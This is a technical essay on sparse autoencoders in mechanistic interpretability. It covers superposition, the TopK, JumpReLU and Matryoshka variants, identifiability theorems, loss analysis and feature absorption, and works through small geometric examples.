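# Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability: Guarantees, Validation and Simpler Alternatives

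## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for its features to be correct?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, and for each position in its input, the larger network computes a vector x of d numbers, called an activation. The autoencoder expresses x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and it grew out of older work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing.

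Single neurons are the obvious thing to inspect first. This works in some image classifiers, where certain neurons respond to curves and little else. It mostly fails in large language models, where a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that the network uses for one concept. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This interference is small if few features are active at once.

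In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

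*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular and don't outnumber the dimensions. The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove superposition either, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

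### The data model

Put as an equation, the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders is

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

The vectors f₁ to fₙ are the features, which are the same for every input. Under superposition, n is larger than d. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ vary with the input, and nearly all of them are zero on any given input. None is negative, because a concept is either absent or present to some degree.

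This assumes that concepts add up, that each has a single direction, and that few are present at once. Any of these assumptions can fail. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in a two-dimensional plane, and no single direction captures a circle. Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

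It is also somewhat unclear what the f's are supposed to be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemistry that nobody has described yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. This definition is also hard to test, because the larger network is hypothetical. The equation is precise, but the definition of a feature is less so, which makes it harder to judge whether an autoencoder has found the right ones.

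### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns the activation into a code z with m entries, where m is usually several times d or more. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of biases, and all four are learned by gradient descent. The function σ sets most entries of the code z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each column of D is an atom, the direction that the matching latent contributes to the sum. Together, the atoms form the dictionary. If everything goes well, the atoms line up with the f's and the latents with the a's. Early papers used "feature" both for what the autoencoder learned and for what the language model supposedly contains, which assumes that the two are the same. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) avoids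 this by using "latent" for what the autoencoder learned.

Older dictionary-learning methods solve a separate optimisation problem to find the code for each input. This is too slow for billions of activations from a language model, so a sparse autoencoder computes each code with only one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity.

A small example shows what this shortcut can and cannot do. Let d = 2 and m = 3, and suppose the three true features are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that the autoencoder has a perfect dictionary, with exactly these three atoms. Let the rows of E be the same three vectors, let the biases be zero, and let σ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

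If the first feature is active at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). Multiplying by E gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero. The code is therefore (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (2, 0), and the error is zero. Three features fit into two dimensions without loss, as long as only one is active at a time.

When the first feature is active at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), and multiplying by E gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code is therefore (1.5, 0, 0), but the correct code is (2, 1, 0). The autoencoder has a perfect atom for the second feature, but that feature's latent stays at zero because interference from the first feature cancels it exactly. The squared error is 0.75. If all three features are active at equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, which no decoder of any kind can distinguish from an input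 with no active features.

### How the versions enforce sparsity

Training needs some pressure towards sparse codes. The natural quantity to penalise is the number of non-zero latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. But a count doesn't change under small adjustments of the weights, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The original recipe penalises the sum of the latents instead, which is known as an L1 penalty:

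loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The user chooses λ, and a larger value gives sparser codes and worse reconstruction. Training could lower the penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Implementations prevent this either by fixing the length of each atom at one or by multiplying each latent in the penalty by the length of its atom, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does. Even then, the penalty biases every active latent downwards, because it favours small values as well as zeros. In the one-feature example above, with λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 1.8, not the true 2.

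TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest entries of the code for each input, setting the rest to zero. The user chooses k, and Barez and colleagues report common values between 32 and 150. Latents that are never among the k largest receive no gradient and can stay inactive permanently, so the standard recipe adds an auxiliary loss that trains these dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

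A fixed k assigns as many latents to a comma as to a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to the whole batch. With k = 40 and a batch of 4,096 inputs, it keeps the 163,840 largest values in the batch, so some inputs get more than 40 latents and others fewer. The user still chooses k. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

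JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, which avoids the downward bias of the L1 penalty. The loss penalises L0 directly, and training uses an approximate gradient for the thresholds. The user still has to choose λ and a bandwidth, which controls how smooth the approximation is. Lieberum and colleagues found that too large a bandwidth reduces accuracy and that the thresholds fail to train at all if it is too small. They settled on 0.001 after sweeps over several layers.

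Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem, called absorption. In a large dictionary, a latent for "punctuation" can fail to fire on commas because a separate "comma" latent partly replaces it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, and added up the errors. The smallest reconstruction uses only the earliest latents, so they have to represent commas without a later "comma" latent. The language-model experiments used BatchTopK for sparsity, so the user chooses k as well as the nested sizes, or a distribution from which to draw them.

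All five versions leave the number of latents, the learning rate and the amount of data to the user as well.

### Five claims

Suppose that someone has trained one of these on a language model and reports that it found the model's features. That sentence could mean any of the following:

1. The dictionary reconstructs the activations well.
2. The data allow only one such dictionary.
3. Training finds that dictionary.
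4. People can understand the atoms.
5. The network uses the atoms in its own computation.

These are different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Good reconstruction is the easiest to check. The standard measure is explained variance, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the data. Researchers report it together with L0, on activations held out from training. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. But reconstruction does little to constrain the directions. In the earlier example of a plane with three features, a dictionary whose four atoms are the two coordinate axes and their negatives reconstructs every point exactly with at most two active latents. It still does if all four atoms are rotated by any angle, yet none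 of these dictionaries contains all three features. Real autoencoders use far fewer active latents than dimensions, which rules out this construction, but some other wrong dictionary might still fit equally well.

The second claim is that the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it up to the order and scale of its atoms. Only a mathematical proof can support this, and the proof will need assumptions about how sparse the codes are and how the features overlap. A separate argument must then show that real activations satisfy those assumptions. Experiments can refute identifiability by finding two different dictionaries that meet the assumptions and fit the data equally well, but a good score from a single trained autoencoder is not evidence either way.

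Even when there is only one right answer, training may miss it, either because gradient descent gets stuck or because a wrong answer has a lower loss. In the two-feature input above, the true code reconstructs perfectly and has a loss of 3λ, while the wrong code has a loss of 0.75 + 1.5λ, which is lower whenever λ exceeds 0.5. The best evidence for this third claim, that training finds the right answer, is a convergence proof or a test on synthetic data, where the experimenter knows the features and can measure the angle between each one and the nearest atom. In a real network the features are unknown, but one can retrain from a different random start and see whether the same atoms return. Getting different atoms counts against the claim, but getting the same ones is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because two runs with the same biased loss can produce the same wrong atoms.

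People or language models judge readability by looking at the inputs that activate a latent and deciding whether a description fits them. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade such examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). These scores need a null baseline, which is the score a deliberately uninformed dictionary would get. Readability is also an odd criterion for correctness, because if a network relies on a concept that people have no word for, the right atom for it will look like noise.

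Testing the last claim requires intervention: one raises or lowers a latent while the network runs and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Templeton and colleagues tested this separately from readability, which they assessed by checking whether the concept was present when the latent fired. A successful intervention shows that the direction has an effect, but not that it is one of the network's own units. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, although the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found. A coarser test replaces the whole activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. This tests the dictionary as a whole but not its individual atoms.

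Shi and colleagues draw a similar set of distinctions, with six levels that run from "some decoder can read the feature" to "the account predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to", and they warn that the levels don't simply imply one another in order. It seems best to call features "correct" only when the second and third claims both hold, meaning that there is a fact about which directions generated the data and that training found those directions. A sparse autoencoder could be wrong in this sense and still look fine. Templeton and colleagues had reconstruction, readable examples and successful interventions, and still said they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

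### What it costs

All this matters more because sparse autoencoders can take a lot of compute and storage to train. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels. They trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (roughly 20 million gigabytes), and used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3. They stored the activations because they wanted to retrain with different settings, and recomputing the data each time would have been less efficient. Google has since released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, which according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

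A good part of the compute goes to searching for settings. The Gemma Scope recipe fixes a learning rate, a bandwidth, a batch size, a starting value for the thresholds and two separate warm-up schedules, and then sweeps λ for each dictionary size. Dictionary size is also a guess. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead after training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports training times for transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. One training run on one layer took about 3 hours on a single H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, while the runs and sweeps for one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 300 hours.

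Researchers are therefore interested in methods with fewer settings. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, has no sparsity coefficient or learning rate. Subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on French text gives a "French" direction without any training. However, as Shi and colleagues note, principal component analysis and the conventional form of independent component analysis return at most d directions, so neither can find every feature if superposition is real.

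## When do the data determine a single dictionary?

Under superposition, each activation gives d equations for n unknown coefficients, where n is larger than d. Infinitely many codes therefore reproduce the activation exactly, and only a sparsity requirement can single one out. This requirement could fail in two ways. Even if the right dictionary is known, an activation might have several equally sparse codes. If the dictionary is unknown, a quite different one might give every activation a code that is just as sparse.

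### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose that two different codes z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and give the same reconstruction. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If

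k < spark/2

there is no such set among 2k atoms, and no activation has two codes with k or fewer non-zero entries. The bound is exact, since at any larger k one can split a dependent set into two halves and get two codes for the same activation. The spark is never more than d + 1, so k can never be more than d/2.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary means checking an enormous number of subsets. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, takes only a comparison of pairs. Call it μ. A set of s atoms is independent whenever (s − 1)μ is below 1, because the overlaps are then too small for the other atoms to cancel any one of them. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique if

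k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The coherence test is easy to check but very pessimistic. By the Welch bound, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.0325, however the atoms are arranged. The test therefore cannot certify codes for such a dictionary with more than 15 non-zero entries, and an autoencoder of this size might well use 40.

The restricted isometry property is a third condition, and it also copes with imperfect reconstruction. It holds at level δ if

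(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. In other words, any 2k atoms behave roughly as if they were perpendicular. If δ is below 1, the spark is above 2k. Moreover, if two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within a distance ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), so small errors cause only small ambiguities. Random dictionaries almost always have enough independence for unique codes once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), as Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, explain. A trained dictionary isn't random, though, and checking one with 4,096 atoms at k = 40 would mean going through about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

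The three unit atoms 120 degrees apart in the plane sum to zero, but any two of them are independent, so the spark is 3. The coherence is 0.5. Both bounds give k < 1.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single non-zero entry. If coefficients may be negative, codes with two non-zero entries are ambiguous. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) has the code (2, 1, 0). Because the atoms sum to zero, subtracting the same number from all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged, so (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) are exact codes too.

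A ReLU autoencoder can't use negative coefficients, which removes the ambiguity in this example. Every exact code for this activation has the form (2 − t, 1 − t, −t). If no entry is negative and at least one is zero, t must be 0. The same reasoning works for every point in the plane, so non-negative codes with at most two non-zero entries are unique here, even though spark and coherence don't guarantee it.

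This doesn't extend very far. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned, each atom equals 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours. An activation with one active feature therefore has a second non-negative code that uses the two neighbours instead. Preferring the sparser code rules out the second one. But if the feature is active together with one of its neighbours, both codes have two non-zero entries, so sparsity no longer distinguishes them.

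### Unique dictionaries

Unique codes don't imply a unique dictionary. If we rotate the three atoms together by any angle, every point in the plane still has exactly one non-negative code with at most two non-zero entries. So if the data fill the plane, the rotated dictionary fits them as well as the original. But if only one feature is ever active at a time, the data lie along three rays, which identify the atoms.

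The classical theorems extend this idea to more active features. Inputs with the same k active features lie in one k-dimensional subspace, which takes up a negligible part of the space when k is small. With k = 2, for instance, the data lie on planes through the origin, and two planes that share a feature meet in the line along that feature. In principle, one can find the planes and recover the atoms from their intersections.

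Hillar and Sommer proved a general version. They assume that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k, that reconstruction is exact, and that every set of k features occurs in the data at least k + 1 times, with random coefficients. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that fits the data with k-sparse codes is the true one, up to order and scale. With ten features, two active at a time, there are 45 pairs, so 135 samples are enough. They also constructed codes that work for every dictionary with a high enough spark, but these need 4,050 samples in the same example.

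An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) also needs k + 1 samples per set, but it makes assumptions about the alternative dictionary as well. According to Hillar and Sommer, it requires that dictionary to meet the spark condition too, and its codes to have exactly k non-zero entries, use every possible set at least k + 1 times, and avoid accidental linear dependencies. Hillar and Sommer removed these assumptions, which is an improvement because nobody can check in advance what a wrong dictionary would look like.

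The theorem's guarantee requires far more samples than anyone could collect from a language model. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible sets, so the guarantee requires roughly 10⁹⁸ activations. The Gemma Scope autoencoders each saw at most 16 billion. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which less data was enough. I am more troubled by the requirement that every combination occur, since most sets of 40 concepts never appear together in any text.

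Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) needed far fewer samples, on the order of n log n, assuming that the codes are random and each feature switches on independently of the others. Their theorem doesn't cover superposition, because it requires a square dictionary, with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Like the other two theorems, it assumes that the dictionary reconstructs the data exactly.

Hillar and Sommer also give a reason not to judge a dictionary by how its atoms look. When researchers compressed image patches with a random matrix and learned a dictionary for the compressed patches, the atoms resembled noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images.

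### Limits on co-occurrence

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, replaced the demand for every combination with a limit on how often two features appear together. Their theorem needs no random model of the codes, covers the case n > d, and doesn't take n as known. It assumes that each activation is an exact non-negative sum of features, and that

- the number of active features per input stays constant as n grows;
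- the average strength of each feature, when it is active, doesn't shrink towards zero;
- the cosine similarity between any two features does shrink towards zero;
- for any two features, the share of one's occurrences on which the other is also active is far below 1/√n.

The last condition comes from a step in the proof that averages the activations over all inputs on which one feature is active. This average contains that feature at substantial strength, plus a little of every other feature in proportion to how often it is active alongside the first. If each of these n other features has a weight of at most ρ, their combined squared length is at most about nρ² relative to the first feature's own, which is negligible only when ρ is far below 1/√n. The average then points almost exactly along the first feature, and any other dictionary has to reproduce the same average.

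Chen and colleagues call this conclusion ε-identifiability. For any rival dictionary that fits the data and meets the same conditions, we can assign each true feature its own group of rival atoms, with no atom in two groups. Some non-negative combination of the atoms in each group then has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with the feature, and ε goes to zero as n grows. If the two dictionaries have the same size, each group is a single atom and the dictionaries match. If the rival is larger, a feature may correspond to several atoms, so the definition allows for feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones.

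The theorem's conditions seem to rule splitting out, however. If two atoms replaced one feature and were always active together, they would violate the co-occurrence limit. If only one were active at a time, each would have to point along the original feature, which would make them too similar. More generally, the conditions apply equally to both dictionaries, so swapping them in the proof shows that each has at least as many atoms as the other. The theorem is therefore stronger than its definition suggests, but less useful for understanding the splitting that researchers observe in practice.

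The co-occurrence limit is also very strict. With n = 65,536, 1/√n is 1/256, so when one feature occurs, any other given feature may accompany it well under 0.4% of the time. The average pair meets this limit easily: if 40 features are active at a time, a given feature accompanies another about 0.06% of the time. But the limit applies to every pair, and many concepts imply others. Every text about jazz is about music, so "music" accompanies "jazz" 100% of the time.

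Common features break the limit even without any such connection. If a feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of everything else, it is also active on 10% of the inputs where any other given feature is active, which is about 25 times the limit. In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) propose a training method whose latents have target firing rates from 10% down to 0.01%, chosen to match the range of feature frequencies in language. The method divides the latents into ten groups by default. If the ratio between successive groups' targets is constant, five groups have targets above the limit of about 0.4%. The conference version keeps the four conditions for its theorem about training but drops the identifiability theorem.

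Some evidence suggests that the threshold matters for training. Chen and colleagues generated data from 256 random features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time, and varied the co-occurrence. The share of features that their algorithm recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. But an algorithm can fail even when the data determine the features, so this doesn't show that the features stop being identifiable at 1/√n.

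### Agreement between trained autoencoders

All these theorems compare a learned dictionary with a true one. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead compare two trained autoencoders with each other. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independently trained copies, given unlimited data, have the same dictionary and codes to within some tolerance, after reordering the atoms and flipping signs where needed. Some tolerance always exists if the codes are bounded, so the definition is informative only when the tolerance is small. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features.

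Their first theorem is that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that gives exactly the same reconstructions with different active latents. For k = 2, one such dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also, up to rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two autoencoders with these same four atoms could therefore assign different concepts to this input. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but whether trained dictionaries resemble them is an empirical question.

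Nelson and colleagues prove a positive result by weakening the restricted isometry property. Their approximate version applies only to sets of atoms that the autoencoder uses. For any two inputs, the atoms of all latents active on either one must be nearly perpendicular to each other. The codes must also vary in three ways. For each atom, some pair of inputs must share that atom and no other. For any two atoms, there must be two inputs, one using each atom, that have no active latents in common. For each set of active latents, the coefficients must fill a region with positive volume. If both autoencoders meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every input well enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Much as in the classical theorems, the proof matches subspaces between the two models and then intersects them.

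The variety conditions are far milder than a 0.4% limit, since the required patterns only have to occur sometimes. But they still exclude cases where one feature implies another. If "music" is active whenever "jazz" is, any two inputs that share "jazz" also share "music", so no two inputs share "jazz" alone.

How well is "well enough"? The proof requires the length of the error x − x̂ to be at most

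ε = ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

where ζ measures how varied the codes within one set of active latents are. For activations of length one, ζ can't exceed 1/√(1 − δ), and it follows that the limit is never above 1/(24√k), whatever the value of δ. At k = 40 this is 0.0066, or a squared error of about 0.00004.

Real autoencoders have errors far above this limit. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with k = 40 and 4,096 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, after scaling the activations to length one. The mean squared error was 0.166, about 3,800 times the limit, and their best variant still had an error of 0.148. Since the average error exceeds the limit, the error can't be below the limit on almost every input.

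The true limit is even lower, because one of the proof's original assumptions was too weak. Nelson and colleagues discovered this while formalising the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The repaired proof works, but its ζ shrinks as the number of possible sets of active latents grows, and at this size that lowers the permitted error by thousands of orders of magnitude. It is also unclear whether δ is below 1 in practice, because δ depends on the worst departure from perpendicular behaviour, while their measurement averages the squared departures. The average was 0.183 for the TopK autoencoder on Pythia, compared with about 0.10 for random directions.

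The theorem therefore gives no assurance about autoencoders trained on language models, though their dictionaries may still be unambiguous. On noise-free synthetic data, the best variant tested also failed to meet the error limit, yet its runs agreed almost perfectly.

### Missing features and implied ones

Large errors matter less if their cause is known. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network has M true features, far more than any autoencoder has latents, and that the error comes from the features the autoencoder leaves out.

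Suppose that M features describe every input exactly with at most K active at a time, that every combination of K features occurs with varied enough strengths, and that no 2K features are close to linearly dependent. Peng and colleagues proved that no other dictionary with the same guarantee of independence can describe the inputs with fewer than K latents each. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K latents on some inputs. They give the example of a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own then takes that word plus another for "no sidewalk", so the merged word saves nothing. Earlier theorems fixed the size of the dictionary and the codes in advance, while this one compares different sizes. It does not cover dictionaries that have more than M atoms and codes that are no shorter.

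The second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that training uses the right K and gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. A dictionary of size m then recovers every feature whose frequency is at least C times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. The co-occurrence condition is much weaker than Chen and colleagues'. For any two features, one must be absent from at least a fixed share of the other's occurrences. If that share is 5%, one feature can be present in up to 95% of the other's occurrences.

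Peng and colleagues give no value for C, and their guarantee can cover few features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only like √m, so going from 512 latents to 131,072 would multiply it by 16. However, simulations recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that small autoencoders share many features with larger ones, and that autoencoders trained on different texts share the features common to both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. Between autoencoders trained on different texts, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal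 components. These results are fairly weak evidence for the theory. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and the autoencoders might match because they share training biases.

Implication, where a parent feature is active whenever its child is, needs separate treatment because it violates even the weaker co-occurrence condition. It is also common, at least among learned latents. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini autoencoder, including "music" and "jazz". Their third theorem covers families of one parent and two children. If such a family is common enough, a sufficiently large autoencoder has latents that fire on almost exactly the right inputs for the parent and for each child.

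The theorem promises nothing about the directions of those latents, and there is a good reason for this. Suppose that "music" is active at strength 3 and "jazz" at strength 1. Then

3 · music + 1 · jazz = 3.5 · music + 1 · (jazz − 0.5 · music)

Both sides give the same activation with two active latents, and the corresponding latents fire on the same inputs. Any positive number could replace the 0.5, and negative numbers can produce absorption. So when one concept implies another, the data can determine when the narrower feature is active without determining its direction. Two researchers could each have a latent that fires exactly on jazz, but adding one researcher's atom to the network's activations might leave "music" unchanged, while adding the other's might suppress it.

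## Does the training loss reward the true features?

Even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, training finds the true features only if no other dictionary has a lower loss. Identifiability doesn't guarantee this. The uniqueness theorems mostly compare dictionaries that use sparse codes to fit the data exactly or almost exactly, whereas a training loss trades error against sparsity and can be lowest for a dictionary other than the true one.

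### Shrinkage

The downward bias of the L1 penalty distorts the strengths and not the directions. For a single feature of strength a whose atom is exactly right, the loss for a latent of size z is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of the loss, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best latent is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1. The penalty subtracts the same λ/2 from every strength, so a strong feature shrinks by only a small fraction, while one weaker than 0.1 gets a latent of zero.

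### Features that occur alone

The true features have the best chance when they hardly ever occur together. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this case. They assume that the features are independent, that each is absent with a probability S close to 1, and that no two have a cosine similarity above a small number M. Their loss is the squared error alone, and sparsity comes only from the activation function. They prove that:

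- up to a remainder of order (1 − S)², the loss is a weighted sum with one term per feature, which is the error on an input containing only that feature;
- for the true dictionary, this sum is at most of order (1 − S)M², because a lone feature's own latent reads it correctly and the other latents add errors only through overlaps of at most M;
- the sum is zero if and only if the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs every feature that occurs alone.

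So the true dictionary is close to optimal. But the condition for zero loss places no requirement on individual atoms, and quite different dictionaries can meet it. For example, suppose the four features are the two coordinate axes and their negatives. Atoms arranged this way can reconstruct the plane at any rotation. If we rotate them 45 degrees from the features, (1, 0) is 0.71 times (0.71, 0.71) plus 0.71 times (0.71, −0.71). The loss is zero, and every atom is 45 degrees from the nearest feature. Tang and colleagues show a similar trained example with four features, almost no error, and learned directions that match none of the features.

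In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about a narrower case, where the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and no two features have a positive cosine similarity. According to their theorem, the true dictionary becomes the only minimiser as S approaches 1 if there are as many latents as features. But the four features above meet all these conditions, and the rotated dictionary also has zero loss, so the uniqueness claim can't be right as stated.

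Cui and colleagues' companion result, that the true dictionary is one of the minimisers, does hold when no two features have a positive overlap. A feature that appears alone then activates only its own latent, because ReLU removes all the interference. However, a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d directions without a positive overlap, so the result covers only mild superposition. It doesn't cover their synthetic data, which have 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40.

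Neither analysis includes a sparsity penalty. When features occur alone, adding an L1 penalty makes the loss favour the true atoms over the rotated ones. If unit-length atoms add up to a feature of length one, their coefficients sum to at least one, and to exactly one only if every atom used points along the feature. The rotated atoms need coefficients that sum to 1.41. A TopK rule with k = 1 also favours the true atoms.

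Features rarely occur alone in the synthetic benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to match their assumptions. It has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so about ten are active on a typical input and two or more are active on 99.95% of inputs. The remainder in their first result covers exactly the inputs with two or more active features. For a fixed number of features, the remainder is small as S approaches 1, but it grows with the number of features, and in the benchmark it covers nearly every input.

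Cui and colleagues also claim that when features that are active together form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary still minimises the squared error, but the codes come out wrong. Take the earlier three features 120 degrees apart, now active at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature vanishing and milder cases feature shrinking, although their loss has no L1 penalty and the cause is interference. Some of the error is unavoidable, because the three features cancel when they are equally active, so no method can tell the true code from (0.4, 0.2, 0). But that code reconstructs the activation exactly and (0.3, 0, 0) doesn't, so some of the error also comes from the encoder.

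The claim about the dictionary fails when features are dense. Suppose each of the three features is active 75% of the time, always at strength 1. Exactly two are then active three times as often as exactly one, and any two add up to the opposite of the third. A dictionary made of the three opposite directions has an expected squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.105 for the true dictionary. The proof seems to wrongly treat an average error of zero as sufficient for a minimum. Features in language models are presumably much sparser than this, but the example shows that the squared error rewards atoms that point where activations often lie, whether or not a single feature produced those activations.

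Their proposed remedy is to give less weight in the squared error to dimensions of the activation in which many features overlap. Nobody knows which dimensions these are in a real network, so they use variance as a proxy and give more weight to dimensions that vary more. On Pythia-160M, with TopK autoencoders and k = 32, this raised an automated readability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers, from a baseline between 72% and 80%. The gains in individual layers ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 points. The score measures how well one language model can predict a latent's activity from a description that another wrote, so the gains are evidence that the latents are more readable, but not that they recover the true features better. On synthetic data, where they could check recovery directly, the weighting brought the latents closer to the true strengths when features were relatively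 dense.

### Absorption

When one feature implies another, the narrower feature never occurs without the broader one. As in the example of "music" and "jazz", the data may then not determine the direction of the narrower feature. The training loss still favors a particular direction, which is usually the wrong one.

Let p be the parent (music) and c the child (jazz), perpendicular and always of strength 1, with c present on half of the inputs that contain p. The true atoms need one active latent for p alone and two for p with c, or 1.5 on average. Replacing them with the atoms p and p + c gives exactly the same reconstruction with only one active latent per input. It also lowers the L1 penalty. The unit-length version of p + c needs a coefficient of 1.41, so the average sum of latents drops from 1.5 to 1.21. A one-layer encoder can produce these codes. The second latent measures the activation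 along c, and the first measures it along p − c, which is 1 for music without jazz and 0 for jazz, so the "music" latent no longer fires on jazz.

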